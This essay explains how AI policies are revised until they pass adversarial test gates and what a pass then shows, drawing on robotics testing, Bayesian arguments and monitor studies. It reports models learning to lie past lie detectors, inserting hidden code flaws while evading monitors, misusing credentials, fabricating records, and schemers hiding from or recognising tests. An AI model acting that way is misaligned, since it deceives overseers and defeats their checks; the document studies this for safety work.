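# Revising an AI policy until it passes an adversarial test: what gets selected and what a pass then shows

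## How an adversarial test gate works and what follows a failure

In an adversarial test gate, an attacker searches for inputs on which a trained AI system behaves badly before the system goes into use. The system may run only if the attacker finds none, or fewer than a set number. Several proposals for the safe use of AI rely on such a gate. Ordinary tests measure average performance, and a system with an excellent average can still do something disastrous once in a million runs.

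The trained system is the *policy*, a term from reinforcement learning (training by trial and error on a reward signal) for a rule that turns inputs into actions. A *failure* is an action bad enough that nobody should run a policy capable of it. The *attacker* can be a person, a program or another AI model. When a policy fails the test, its developers usually change it or train another, then test again until one passes. The policy that finally runs has therefore been selected as well as trained, and that selection depends on which failures the attacker can find.

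In *Rigorous Agent Evaluation*, Uesato, Kumar and colleagues (2018) tested policies that keep a humanoid robot on its feet in a physics simulator. At each step, the policy receives 67 numbers describing the body's joints and their motion, and it outputs movements. Each run, or episode, starts from one standing pose, and the policy fails if the head drops below 0.7 metres. The attacker can choose only the starting pose. All the poses come from recordings in which another policy stayed upright, so it is possible to stay upright from each of them. A gate could allow the policy to run if it never falls in 10,000 episodes with starting poses chosen by the attacker. The simulated fall stands in for an accident that would hurt someone.

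### Why random testing is not enough

The simplest attacker draws starting poses at random from those the policy will meet in use. If the policy fails in a fraction p of such episodes, it gets through n independent episodes without a failure with probability (1 − p)ⁿ, which is close to e^(−np) for small p. A test of n = 1/p episodes therefore misses the problem about 37% of the time. To show that the failure rate is below ε, a tester needs at least about 1/ε episodes without a failure, and about 3/ε for the customary 95% confidence.

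For rare failures, these numbers become impractically large. Uesato and colleagues imagine a car company that judges the harm of one at-fault crash to outweigh the benefit of 100 million miles of faultless driving. The company should keep the car off the road if it causes more than one crash per 100 million miles, but checking this by random testing would take at least 100 million miles of driving.

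The humanoid results show the same pattern on a smaller scale. The middle one of five policies fell once in about 110,000 random episodes, so it would pass a gate of 10,000 random episodes 91% of the time. Catching it with 95% probability would take about 330,000 episodes, while training it took fewer than 300,000. Uesato and colleagues also compared 50 versions of a humanoid policy, saved at different points in training. In random testing, 36 of the 50 never fell, so the tester had no basis for choosing among those 36.

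Language models receive far more inputs, and far more varied ones. Yang, Mittal and colleagues (2026) point out in *Rare Event Estimation via Iterative Unalignment* that with a billion people running AI agents, a failure with a one-in-a-billion chance per run will happen many times. They are concerned with randomness in the model's own output, since the same prompt can lead to a harmless continuation a million times and a harmful one the next time. As with varied inputs, an event of probability p turns up about once in 1/p runs.

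A tester can address the problem by extrapolating. The tester scores each test input by how close it came to causing a failure, for example by the probability that the model's reply is harmful, and uses the highest scores in the test to predict the highest scores in use. This works when the worst test inputs resemble the worst inputs in use, but the prediction can be wrong when they don't. *Training Agents to Fail Predictably* (2026) reports such an error with toxic prompts from WildChat, a collection of real chatbot conversations. The score was the probability that a reply would begin with an offensive word, and the prediction was too low for all eleven language models tested.

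### A learned attacker, step by step

The alternative to random testing is to run trials where failures are likely. If the tester knew the probability of failure f(x) for every starting condition x, the best attack would be to run the policy from the x with the highest f(x) until it failed. But learning f from the finished policy requires many examples of failure, and that policy falls only once in 110,000 episodes. Collecting enough falls to train a predictor would take several times the resources used to train the policy.

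Uesato and colleagues avoided this problem by learning from records already kept from earlier in training, when the policy was worse and fell often. Their method has three stages.

1. Collect the records of training episodes, leaving out the very beginning, when the policy fails at almost everything. Each record holds the starting condition, whether the policy failed, and a description of the policy at that moment: how far training had got and, where it applies, how much random noise the training procedure was adding to the actions.
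2. Train a neural network on these records to predict the probability of failure from the starting condition and the description of the policy.
3. Draw a large batch of ordinary starting conditions (1,000 for driving, 10,000 for the humanoid), score them all with the network, and run the finished policy only on the one with the highest score. Repeat with a fresh batch until the policy fails.

The method saves computation because scoring a condition takes almost none compared with running the policy. The attacker draws fresh batches of conditions because the network might be wrong about the condition it scores highest overall, and testing that condition repeatedly would then reveal nothing.

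The network can badly misestimate how often the finished policy fails and still be useful, because the attacker uses only its ranking of starting conditions. Suppose the true probability of failure is g(x)·h(θ), where g measures how hard the starting condition x is and h measures how unreliable the policy θ is. The network learns g quickly from old records, because weak policies fail often, but it learns little from them about h for the finished policy. An error in h multiplies every score by the same amount, so it doesn't change the ranking.

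Uesato and colleagues tried this on the humanoid and on a car in a racing simulator. In the simulator, the attacker chooses the shape of the track, and any collision with a wall counts as a failure. They compared the method with random testing and with *replay*, which re-runs the starting conditions that caused failures during training, most recent first. The table shows the median expected number of episodes before the first failure across five policies, with the lowest and highest values in brackets.

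| | Learned attacker | Random testing | Replay of old failures |
|---|---|---|---|
| Driving | 5 (3–11) | 1,000 (200–2,700) | found nothing |
| Humanoid | 33 (19–56) | 110,000 (60,000–180,000) | 10,000 (9,000–220,000) |

In computing time, the median humanoid search went from 77 hours to 6 minutes, plus 70 minutes to train the predictor.

Replay takes little compute, and the replay column shows that it beat random testing by a wide margin on most of the humanoid policies. On one of the five, it found no failures, and the testers had to use random poses instead. That policy had learned to cope with the poses that once toppled it but could still fall from others. In driving, fewer than 20 of the old training tracks were of a kind the test allowed, and the finished policies crashed on none of them. A gate that used only replay would have passed every driving policy, although the learned attacker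 could crash a typical one within about five episodes.

A single failure is enough for a policy to fail a strict gate, but it does not show how often the policy fails. To estimate that rate, Uesato and colleagues sampled starting conditions in proportion to a power of their predicted risk, then corrected for the bias by giving each failure less weight the more they had favoured its starting condition. On the humanoid, getting within a factor of three of the true rate with 95% reliability took 15,000 episodes, compared with 510,000 under random sampling. With the same estimator, they could pick from the 50 saved versions a policy more than three times as robust as the one random testing would have given them. However, if the predictor gives low scores to conditions that do cause failures, the attacker seldom tries them, and with a limited number of trials the estimate will usually be too low.

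### Whether the finished policy fails like its predecessors

All this depends on the assumption, stated by Uesato and colleagues, that the finished policy fails in ways related to how its earlier versions failed. If its failures are very different, the old records don't help predict them.

Later methods keep the assumption. Biagiola and Tonella (2023), in *Testing of Deep Reinforcement Learning Agents with Surrogate Models*, also trained a predictor on training failures, but used it to guide a search that gradually alters starting conditions. They found 50% more failures than with the 2018 sampling scheme. Xu, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *DreamTest*, trained a model to simulate whole episodes. Limited to 50 real runs, their best combinations found on average 14.5 new failures on a parking task, 21.5 on a humanoid task and 12.2 on a driving task. Random testing found fewer than one on the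 parking task and fewer than one on the driving task.

Xu and colleagues also checked the assumption more directly than anyone before them in this line of work. They ran the finished policies from logged starting conditions and found that the outcome differed from the logged one in 2.0% of cases on parking, 7.9% on the humanoid and 10.0% on driving. These rates are low partly because most cases were passes both times, whereas the attacker searches for failures. On the humanoid, the log held roughly 750 failures, of which 439 became passes, while 406 old passes became failures. So more than half of the old failures had gone, and more than half of the finished policy's failures were on poses that an earlier version had survived. Chance explains part of this, since each result comes from a single run and the same start can end differently on another.

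Even so, the predictor trained on the old records ranked a failing case above a passing one 80 to 83% of the time, whether Xu and colleagues scored it against the old outcomes or the new ones. The kinds of situation that cause trouble seem to carry over between versions more than the particular instances do. A sharp bend, for example, is hard for every version of the driver. That is enough for a learned attacker but much less useful for replay. It also suggests that the assumption is safest in tasks where the difficulty lies in the physics and every version of the policy has to face it. A predictor can't learn from the records about a failure that first appears in the finished policy, or one that depends on something no training episode contained.

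Yang and colleagues take a similar approach with language models, but they create the less reliable model deliberately. They alter the original model's weights until the rare event becomes common, sample from the altered copy, and correct the count so that it applies to the original. For events with a probability below one in ten million, this was on average more than 800 times as efficient as plain sampling. The models were small (the larger had about 2.6 billion parameters), and the researchers could independently establish the true probability of the events they tested, which isn't possible for the accidents that people worry about.

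### The case for searching, and its limit

The alignment researcher Paul Christiano set out the general argument for this kind of search in early 2018. A powerful system that fails may quickly do irreversible damage, so good average behaviour on the training inputs is not enough. Developers need some assurance that the system will never fail *too* badly, even on unfamiliar inputs or with small probability. The natural approach is to train an adversary to look for inputs that cause a catastrophe. Developers then train the system on any the adversary finds, and if it finds none, they hope that none exist. Christiano was mainly concerned with failures in which a system uses its abilities for a harmful end, and less with incompetence. He also thought the approach much more promising when the overseer is considerably smarter than the system being tested, because someone has to recognise a catastrophe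 when the adversary produces one.

Christiano's own objection is that however hard the developers test, there will probably be failures the adversary did not notice. He gives an example in which the Nth failure takes 2ᴺ seconds to find. The sixteenth then takes about 18 hours, the twenty-fourth more than six months, and the thirtieth 34 years, so doubling the length of the search yields only one more failure. If a second of ordinary use were as likely to expose a failure as a second of the adversary's search, a million copies of the policy in use would run into about 20 more failures than the adversary found in the same period. Nobody knows whether real failures thin out at this rate, and Christiano did not say that they do. But the example shows that a search can find nothing even when many failures lie just beyond its budget. The adversary has to find them all, because a single missed failure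 is enough to cause an accident.

A search that finds no failures also means little if the attacker is weak. In *Identifying and eliminating bugs in learned predictive models*, Kohli, Dvijotham and colleagues (2019) note that many image classifiers looked robust under weak attacks but got almost nothing right under stronger ones. They add that no amount of testing gives a formal guarantee.

### After a failed test

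A developer whose policy has failed can respond in three ways. A *redraw* discards the policy and trains a new one, without using the test result as a training signal. A *patch* changes the failed policy so as to remove the failures that the attacker found. The third response is to train against the attacker, which means folding its finds into training continually and often retraining the attacker on each new version of the policy. As a loop:

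```
policy   = train()
attacker = build_attacker()

repeat:
    found = attacker.search(policy, budget)   # inputs that caused a failure
    if count(found) <= limit:                 # limit is 0 for a strict gate
        run(policy)
        stop

    choose one response:
        REDRAW:         policy = train(new_seed)         # ignore found
        PATCH:          policy = repair(policy, found)   # same attacker
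        TRAIN AGAINST:  policy = train_more(policy, found)
                        attacker = retrain(attacker, policy)
```

The loop ends only when a policy passes. It doesn't count rounds, so a policy that passes on round forty gets the same permission as one that passes on round one. The three responses to a failure differ in how much of the attacker's findings reaches the next policy, and what a pass shows depends on that amount.

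In practice, these responses overlap. After OpenAI held back its GPT-6.1 Astra model in September 2026, it hoped to start new training runs from the same base model, according to a Wall Street Journal report quoted in thezvi's blog post *Astra 6.1 Pulled As Insufficiently Aligned*. This is close to a redraw if the developers can keep what they learned from the failed tests out of the new runs. For settings where one action can be catastrophic, Ziegler, Nix and colleagues (2022) propose the simplest form of the third response, which is to generate examples that make the model fail and train on them. Uesato and colleagues did something similar by hand when they trained their driving policies on tracks with sharper turns than the test would contain. The failure rate fell roughly twentyfold, but the learned attacker still crashed these policies within about five episodes.

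By late 2026, the attacker at a leading AI company is likely to be an AI agent. OpenAI's *How we measure alignment* acknowledges that nobody can put a model in every possible environment, so the company gives auditor agents a large amount of computing power to look for misbehaviour. These agents change a task or its surroundings, watch what the model does, and adapt their next attempt. They have caught models using other people's credentials to finish a job, and making up replacement records without telling the user. When a finding exposes a gap in the existing tests, staff confirm it and turn it into a fixed test, which they use to compare later models and to check whether a remedy worked.

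OpenAI's gate is looser than the one in the loop. Its *Managing frontier AI risk* (2026) requires a safety review before a model moves from research to use by staff, and another before release to the public. Reviewers weigh the auditors' findings together with evidence from training, monitoring and internal use, so the decision does not rest on a single count of failures. OpenAI wants adversarial auditing to become a core source of evidence for its safety cases, which are structured arguments that a system's risks are acceptable. It has also let in outside evaluators. In *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators*, thezvi reports that the evaluation group Apollo Research will work there, and that one of the claims it will examine is that strong evaluations and red teaming (deliberate attempts to provoke bad behaviour) do not bring out attempts at subversion.

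## What a pass shows after redrawing, patching or training

Developers can get a policy past a test by discarding the failures and starting again, or by training one policy until it stops failing. On paper the two passes look the same. In March 2025 the alignment researcher Matt MacDermott argued that they are worth very different amounts. He used a small numerical example, which *Should We Train Against (CoT) Monitors?*, a later review of the debate, restates. (CoT stands for chain of thought, the reasoning that a language model writes out before it answers.)

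In the example, the developers have a list of ideas for training an *aligned* policy, meaning one that tries to do what they intend. Most of the ideas are bad, so a policy trained on a random idea is aligned only 10% of the time. This 10% is the *base rate*, the share of untested policies that are aligned. The developers also have a fairly good test, which 90% of aligned policies pass and 90% of misaligned ones fail.

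### Redrawing until a policy passes

Out of 1,000 policies made this way, 100 are aligned, and 90 of those pass. Of the 900 misaligned policies, 90 also pass. A policy that passes therefore has a 50% chance of being aligned. If the developers discard each failure and draw again, the next policy comes from the same mix, so the one that finally passes still has a 50% chance. This follows from Bayes' rule, the standard formula for revising a probability given new evidence. The calculation assumes that the attempts are independent and the three percentages are right, but it assumes nothing about how neural networks learn.

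Redrawing until a policy passes, however, makes developers more likely to run a misaligned one, even though the test is just as good as when they try only once. Developers who test one policy and give up if it fails run an aligned policy 9% of the time, a misaligned one 9% of the time, and nothing otherwise. Developers who redraw until a policy passes always end up running one, and it is misaligned half the time.

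The 50% also depends heavily on the inputs. MacDermott accepts that if only 1% of policies are aligned, and aligned ones are only twice as likely to pass, a policy that passes has about a 2% chance of being aligned. He adds that several decent tests could together be as informative as one very good test. With his original numbers, a policy that passed two such tests would have a 90% chance of being aligned. But the tests would have to be independent, so that a misaligned policy that passes one is no more likely than any other misaligned policy to pass the next.

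### Training against the test

For training, MacDermott also assumes that the test is easy to evade, meaning that every misaligned policy that fails it has a close neighbour, with almost the same weights, that is also misaligned but passes. Developers usually train a policy by gradient descent, which makes many small changes to the weights, each meant to lower a penalty score. If failing the test adds to the penalty, the easiest way to lower the score is to move to the passing neighbour. The aligned policies that failed move to their own passing neighbours. In the end every policy passes, and 10% are aligned, as before.

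MacDermott compares this to looking for someone who speaks French to give a million pounds to. Stopping strangers and asking them to translate a sentence will probably find a French speaker, but someone who first puts up a poster with the sentence and the prize on it will meet people who have looked up the translation.

The 50% follows from Bayes' rule, but the 10% is MacDermott's judgement that gradient descent has a shorter path to evasion than to real improvement. Whether it does can vary from case to case, and MacDermott himself says nobody can be sure how an added penalty changes the path that gradient descent takes.

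In *Preference Learning with Lie Detectors can Induce Honesty or Evasion*, Cundy and Gleave (2025) built a set of 65,000 questions, each with a truthful and a deceptive answer, and trained a lie detector that reads a language model's internal activity. Simulated raters then gave 2 points to a lie that the detector missed, 1 point to a truthful answer and −1 to a lie that the detector caught, so the model could score highest by lying undetected.

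Cundy and Gleave used reinforcement learning to train a model on its own answers, and how often it lied afterwards depended on how many lies the lie detector caught. With a detector that caught 57% of lies, the trained model lied in 93% of its answers, nearly always in ways the detector missed. With one that caught 95%, it lied in 8%. Models also stayed mostly honest with a weaker detector if they were strongly penalized for drifting from an honest starting model, or if they were trained on a fixed set of answers and so couldn't try out new ones.

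A loophole existed even with the better detectors, but the training seems not to have found it. Cundy and Gleave think there were too few undetected lies in the data for the scoring model to learn to score them highly. This shows how much MacDermott's conclusion depends on the words "easy to evade". Knowing that a test catches 90% of misaligned policies gives little indication of how quickly training will find a way round it. Cundy and Gleave expect that larger models may need fewer examples to find such a loophole, although lie detectors also improve as models grow.

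Their setting was harsher than MacDermott's because the raters actively preferred lies they didn't notice, but milder because the model had already been trained for honesty. They also measured the share of dishonest answers from each model, while MacDermott's percentages are shares of whole policies. So the experiment shows that training against a test can lead to either outcome, but its figures can't replace his 10%.

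*Should We Train Against (CoT) Monitors?* cites an Anthropic experiment that points to another condition. Anthropic trained Claude Sonnet 3.7 to insert hidden flaws into code without alerting a monitor. When the monitor saw only the code, the model used its reasoning to devise subtler flaws. When the monitor also saw the reasoning, the model used that reasoning to argue that the flaw was harmless. But when the model had to evade both monitors at once, its reasoning no longer helped it insert flaws undetected. Evading several different tests together may be much harder than evading each one alone.

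### How much real improvement training must bring

*When should we train against a scheming monitor* quantifies the judgement about training. It divides policies into three groups, based on whether they are scheming (hiding aims that their developers would reject) and whether the monitor can catch them. In its example, roughly 30% are aligned, 60% are schemers that the monitor can catch and 10% are schemers that it can't.

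Suppose that training removes the catchable schemers and leaves the other two groups in the same proportion to each other. The aligned share rises from 30% to 75%, but the share of uncatchable schemers also rises, from 10% to 25%. A reader's comment on the same post points out that restarting training after each detection has this effect, as long as the restarts are independent.

Training could do better than a pure filter if it also turned would-be schemers into aligned policies. Let R be the factor by which training improves the ratio of aligned policies to uncatchable schemers. In the example that ratio starts at 3 to 1. To keep uncatchable schemers at 10% once the catchable ones have gone, it has to reach 9 to 1, so R must be at least 3. In general, training leaves the chance of an uncatchable schemer no higher than before only if

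R ≥ 1 + P(catchable schemer) / P(aligned).

The more policies the monitor catches, the higher this bar is. According to the post, if many separately trained policies turn out to be schemers, then the process tends to produce schemers, and training will probably lead some of them to hide their scheming. More examples of bad behaviour may well help training if they all come from one policy.

Nobody knows how to measure R well. Developers could train against some monitors and test with others, but a good result might not carry over to situations that none of the monitors cover. The bar also concerns only uncatchable schemers. A developer about to give a policy a lot of power might accept more uncatchable schemers in return for a better chance of alignment, because with that much power even a catchable schemer could do terrible damage.

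### Where patching falls

A patch starts from a policy that has already failed. In MacDermott's example, 820 of 1,000 policies fail, and only 10 of those 820, about 1.2%, are aligned. If a patch changes the test result and nothing else, the patched policy passes, but its chance of being aligned is still about 1.2%.

Suppose the developers run every policy that passes without a patch and patch the other 820 in this superficial way. All 1,000 now pass and 100 are aligned, the same 10% that MacDermott expects from training. But a policy that passed without a patch has a 50% chance of being aligned, while a patched one has a 1.2% chance. Someone told only that a policy passed can't tell which group it belongs to.

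A patch that removes the cause of the failure is worth much more. A patched policy would be as trustworthy as one that passed unaided only if the patch made about half of the misaligned policies aligned. Where patching falls between redrawing and training therefore depends on what the developers change. *Should We Train Against (CoT) Monitors?* lists a range of options. Penalising the behaviour that the test found is close to MacDermott's case of training against the test. Developers can also repair the training task that rewarded cheating, or have another model describe the misbehaviour in general terms and then train on a principle drawn from that description. The review's conjecture is that training on such a principle would produce less hidden misbehaviour than a plain penalty. Developers can also go back to an earlier stage of training, and the further back they go, the closer they come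 to a redraw.

Engineers who assess safety-critical software have long had to decide how much credit to give a repair. Littlewood and Wright (1997), in *Some conservative stopping rules for the operational testing of safety-critical software*, give no credit, because the removed fault may have caused only a tiny part of the system's unreliability and the repair may have introduced a worse one.

Littlewood, Salako and colleagues (2020), in *On Reliability Assessment When a Software-based System Is Replaced*, show that a little doubt about a change can greatly raise the worst-case estimate of a system's failure rate. Suppose a system fails on one demand in 1,000, and its engineers are 90% confident that the new version is no worse. If it is worse, they don't know by how much. The new version's expected failure rate could then be as high as about 10%, a hundred times the old rate.

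Littlewood and colleagues prove that even when assessors are certain a change has helped, they can be too optimistic if they start from their beliefs about the old system and update them on the new system's tests. As an invented example, suppose an unpatched policy is equally likely to be faultless or to fail one time in 10. If it gets through 100 random trials without a failure, the bad case is almost ruled out, and its expected failure rate is about 1 in 380,000. Now suppose a patch is certain to have cut the bad case to one failure in 100. The patched policy is at least as good in either case, but the test is much less informative because even a faulty policy now has a fair chance of getting through 100 trials. After the same clean test, the patched policy's expected failure rate is about 1 in 370.

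### When test results leak into training

Some training procedures resemble redrawing. In *rejection sampling*, developers have a model produce many outputs, discard those that score badly and often train the model on the rest. This discards individual outputs rather than the whole policy, as a redraw would, and the training shifts the model's weights towards whatever the scoring favoured. *Consistency Training Can Entrench Misalignment* (2026) reports that such training, with a separate model doing the scoring, reduced one broad kind of misbehaviour in 15 of 20 runs, by half a percentage point on average, but systematically increased sycophancy, the habit of telling users what they want to hear.

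Results can also reach the training by accident. Developers often want to keep a model's written reasoning out of the training signal so that it stays useful for monitoring. Redwood Research's *Anthropic repeatedly accidentally trained against the CoT, demonstrating inadequate processes* describes technical errors that exposed this reasoning to the training signal in Claude Opus 4.6 and Sonnet 4.6. One error went unnoticed for a long time. Similar exposure occurred with Opus 4, apparently because Anthropic had not clearly decided whether to avoid it.

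Even a small leak could matter. In a similar accident, OpenAI graded models' reasoning during reinforcement learning, and Redwood Research's *A review of "Investigating the consequences of accidentally grading CoT during RL"* considers what might have followed. If the grader marked a model down only in the rare episodes where its reasoning mentioned misaligned goals, the model could learn to leave those goals out without changing anything else, and a general measure of how easy its reasoning is to monitor would stay the same. OpenAI staff told the reviewer that they thought this unlikely. Still, a developer's statement that a test played no part in training needs checking, because the 50% in MacDermott's example depends on that statement being true.

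### A better base rate or a better test

MacDermott's comparison holds the base rate at 10%. A published reply to him argues that this leaves out half of the problem, because training on a test can also make aligned policies more common. The reply writes Bayes' rule in terms of odds:

odds of alignment after a pass = base-rate odds × P(pass | aligned) / P(pass | misaligned)

In MacDermott's example the base-rate odds are 1 to 9 and the fraction is 0.9/0.1, or 9, so the odds after a pass are even. Training against the test will usually shrink the fraction, and once every policy passes it is 1. But training may also increase the base-rate odds. If it raised the share of aligned policies from 10% to 60%, a policy that passed would have a 60% chance of being aligned, compared with 50% from redrawing, even though the test had become useless. If it raised the share only to 40%, redrawing would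 be better. With these numbers, once every policy passes, training has to have increased the base-rate odds ninefold to match redrawing.

The reply offers a hypothesis for why such a gain is possible, but no experiment to support it. A model's values may settle early in training, before it is capable enough to fake its way through a test. Pressure from the test at that stage might shape the values themselves, while the same pressure later would only teach the model to pretend. Cundy and Gleave's mostly honest models show at least that training with a detector doesn't have to end in evasion.

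The fraction can also fall below 1, and then a pass counts against a policy. The reply's example is a test that favours models that admit few mistakes. A dishonest model can do well on it by admitting nothing, while an honest model with small flaws will do badly.

Cost also weakens the case for redrawing. Only 18% of policies pass in MacDermott's example, so developers need between five and six attempts on average. In the reply's example, each training run costs $10 billion, and an organisation might be willing to discard only a few. With three attempts, there is a 55% chance that none passes, in which case the developers would have to stop or run a policy that had failed. If they can afford only one run, the base rate matters more to them than how well the test separates good policies from bad.

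Neither argument gives a general rule. MacDermott shows what developers lose when they train on a test, and the reply shows what they might gain. Developers can estimate the loss by checking how many policies known to be misaligned still pass. The gain is much harder to measure because they have already trained on the test they would have used to measure it.

### When attempts share the same weaknesses

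The 50% figure for redrawing assumes that each attempt is an independent draw with a known 10% chance of success, and in practice neither assumption is likely to be true. A reader of MacDermott's argument objected that alignment may be easy, so that many of the ideas work, or hard, so that almost none do. The reply adds that the ideas come from the same community, often from the same people, and that successive runs may differ only in a few settings. OpenAI reportedly hoped to start new runs for GPT-6.1 Astra from the same base model, and those runs would have shared any weakness that came from it.

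If the attempts share weaknesses, each failure is evidence about the next attempt. As an illustration, suppose it is equally likely that none of the developers' ideas work or that 20% of them do. The overall base rate is still 10%, and the test is the same as before.

1. If no ideas work, every policy is misaligned, so each one passes with probability 0.10 and fails with probability 0.90. If 20% work, a policy passes with probability 0.2 × 0.9 + 0.8 × 0.1 = 0.26 and fails with probability 0.74.
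2. On the first attempt, the chance that a policy is aligned and passes is 0.5 × 0.2 × 0.9 = 0.09. The chance that it passes at all is 0.5 × 0.10 + 0.5 × 0.26 = 0.18. A first-time pass therefore gives a 50% chance of alignment, as in MacDermott's example.
3. Now suppose that the first ten policies fail. The probability of this is 0.90¹⁰ ≈ 0.349 if no ideas work and 0.74¹⁰ ≈ 0.049 if 20% do. The chance that any of the ideas work has fallen from 50% to 0.049 / (0.049 + 0.349), or about 12%.
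4. The eleventh policy is aligned and passes with probability 0.124 × 0.2 × 0.9 ≈ 0.022. It passes at all with probability 0.876 × 0.10 + 0.124 × 0.26 ≈ 0.120. If it passes, its chance of being aligned is about 19%.

| Failures before the pass | Chance, just before the pass, that any ideas work | Chance that the passing policy is aligned |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 50% | 50% |
| 5 | 27% | 34% |
| 10 | 12% | 19% |
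| 20 | 2% | 3% |

Ten failures in a row would not be unusual here, since they happen about 20% of the time. Even before they start, developers who plan to redraw until a policy passes have less than a 50% chance of ending up with an aligned one. If none of the ideas work, a misaligned policy will still pass eventually. If 20% work, the policy that passes is aligned 69% of the time. Averaging the two cases gives about a 35% chance of alignment.

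The effect is even stronger when the attempts are nearly identical. Suppose the developers have one training recipe and change only the random seed between attempts. There is a 10% chance that the recipe always produces aligned policies and a 90% chance that it never does. After one failure and one pass, the two results cancel out, and the chance of alignment is back to 10%.

For these reasons, any report of a pass should give the number of attempts. In the illustration, someone who knows only that a policy passed after as many redraws as it took should put its chance of alignment at 35%. If they learn that it passed on the first attempt, they should raise that to 50%, and if they learn of ten earlier failures, they should lower it to 19%. The policy and its test result are the same each time. (A policy can also pass by luck when the test is noisy, which is another reason to count.)

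Similarly, Littlewood and Wright showed that software for shutting down a nuclear reactor may need a longer test after it fails and is repaired. Some people had proposed repeating the original test as if the software were new. The target was fewer than one failure per 1,000 demands, with 99% confidence, which takes 4,602 test demands in a row without a failure. If the software fails on the first demand, the repaired version should have to get through another 6,634 without a failure. If it fails on the 1,000th, the figure is 5,635. After nine failures, the total number of demands, old and new, should be 18,778.

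With this target, a failure late in the test makes the next test shorter, because the long clean run before it still counts as evidence. Littlewood and Wright prefer to set the target as a high probability of handling a given number of future demands without failure. Under that rule, every failure, however late, makes the next test longer than the original.

They also considered the equivalent of a redraw, in which the engineers scrap the system and build a new one. They thought some of the evidence against the old system might also apply to the new one, because the same team might make similar mistakes or the problem might simply be hard. A developer should therefore include abandoned runs when it counts its attempts, and record what it changed after each one.

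## Which failures are left after patching

The failures that remain after many rounds of patching tend to be harder to find than the ones the policy started with, because the attacker has already found most of the easy ones. This is true even if every patch removes the failures it targets and causes no new ones, which is an optimistic assumption.

### Remaining risk when every patch works

Call a set of failures that a single patch removes together a *failure mode*. All of a walking robot's falls from a deep crouch might form one mode. Mode i causes a failure in a fraction pᵢ of ordinary uses, and the attacker finds it in any one round with probability qᵢ. It survives k rounds with probability (1 − qᵢ)ᵏ, so the expected risk per use after k rounds is

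remaining risk = Σ pᵢ(1 − qᵢ)ᵏ

In *Evaluating Testing Methods by Delivered Reliability*, Frankl, Hamlet and colleagues (1998) used this sum to compare ways of testing software. They warn that a mode depends on the programmer as well as the program, since two programmers may respond to the same failure with changes that remove different sets of failing inputs. The sum assumes that everyone would make the same change.

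During testing, developers see how many new failure modes the attacker finds, rather than the risk. The expected number in the next round is Σ qᵢ(1 − qᵢ)ᵏ. This sum weights each mode by qᵢ, whereas the risk weights it by pᵢ, so the sum can fall much faster than the risk.

Suppose a policy has twenty failure modes, each occurring in one use in 10,000. In each round, the attacker finds each of the first ten with probability 0.5 and each of the other ten with probability 0.01.

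| Rounds completed | Expected finds in the next round | Remaining risk per use | Chance that the next round finds nothing |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 5.1 | 0.0020 | 0.1% |
| 5 | 0.25 | 0.00098 | 78% |
| 10 | 0.095 | 0.00091 | 91% |
| 20 | 0.082 | 0.00082 | 92% |
| 50 | 0.061 | 0.00061 | 94% |
| 100 | 0.037 | 0.00037 | 96% |

After ten rounds, the expected number of failures found per round has dropped by 98%, but the risk in use has dropped by only about 55%. The failure modes that are easy to find are almost certainly gone, but about nine of the ten hard ones remain. Halving the risk again takes another 69 rounds, most of which will find nothing.

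A strict gate lets the policy run after its first clean round. In this example, that is about the fourth round on average, when the policy still has a little over half of its original risk. Waiting for a clean eleventh round would hardly help, because a policy with no failures would always pass that round and this one would pass it 91% of the time. A pass is therefore only about 1.1 times as likely for a policy with no failures as for this one.

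Software testers can estimate how much a search still has to find. In *fuzzing*, a program feeds another program huge numbers of automatically generated inputs. *STADS* (2018) estimates the chance that the next input will produce a new behaviour, using the Good–Turing estimator, which divides the number of behaviours seen exactly once by the number of inputs tried. In one fuzzing campaign the estimate was 7 in a million after twelve hours and 0.8 in a million after a day. Testers can soundly use it to decide whether to keep fuzzing, and it also puts an upper limit on the chance that the next generated input exposes a vulnerability. But the estimate applies to the inputs that the fuzzer generates. It corresponds to the second column of the table, and is little guide to the third unless users supply the same kinds of input.

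In *Software Testing Techniques*, Beizer (1990) gave an early statement of the problem, which he called the pesticide paradox. He wrote that every method of preventing or finding bugs leaves behind subtler bugs that it cannot deal with. In the example, the hard modes were there from the start, and patching raises their share of the remaining modes from half to more than 99% without any failure having to become subtler.

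### When the attacker is good at finding the wrong failures

All twenty modes in the example do equal harm. The outcome can be worse if the modes the attacker finds easily also matter least. Frankl and colleagues describe a "debugger's nightmare", in which testers find and fix one failure after another, but each has so little effect in ordinary use that the program is no more reliable than before.

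They also give a numerical example in which a search finds a large failure region quickly but small ones very slowly. A program has one large failure region, which causes a failure in one use in 1,000, and 19 small ones, each causing a failure in one use in 10,000. One tester draws inputs at random from ordinary use. The other divides the possible inputs into twenty parts, one for each region, and tests each part equally often. The second tester's inputs hit the large region in 5% of the tests in its part, but they hit a small region only once in 100,000 tests.

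A developer who compared the two methods after 400 tests would choose the second tester, whose program has an expected failure rate of 0.00226, against 0.00250 for random testing. The rates are equal at about 1,318 tests. After 10,000, random testing has lowered the rate to 0.0007, while the second tester's rate has stopped falling at 0.0019 because that tester has removed the large region and, on average, none of the small ones.

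Frankl and colleagues also work out how a tester should divide a fixed amount of detecting power among the regions. A tester with time for only one test should put all of it on the region that fails most often in use. With more tests, the power should be spread more widely, and as the number of tests grows without limit, the best division gives every region the same chance of detection. An attacker well suited to a single round of patching may therefore be badly suited to the fortieth. However, a tester can follow the rule exactly only if they already know the regions, and then they wouldn't need to search for them.

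Developers can instead retrain the attacker after each patch, which may make it better at finding the surviving modes that a fixed attacker keeps missing. A policy that recognises a test and behaves well during it can also make qᵢ small without making mode i any rarer in use.

### A guarantee from testing on real use

If testers draw each input at random from real use, each failure mode is as likely to appear in a trial as in a real use. Bishop and Bloomfield's *A Conservative Theory for Long Term Reliability Growth Prediction* shows that this puts an upper limit on the remaining failure rate, even if nobody knows how often each fault causes a failure. The argument has four steps.

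1. A fault that causes failures at a rate λ gets through a time t without causing one with probability e^(−λt). If it does cause one, the developers remove it.
2. A surviving fault adds λ to the program's failure rate. Its expected contribution after time t is therefore λe^(−λt).
3. This contribution is small when λ is large, because the developers have almost certainly found the fault. It is also small when λ is tiny, because the fault hardly ever matters. Its derivative with respect to λ is (1 − λt)e^(−λt), which is zero when λ = 1/t. The largest possible contribution is therefore 1/(et), where e is about 2.718.
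4. With N faults at the start, the expected failure rate after time t is at most N/(et).

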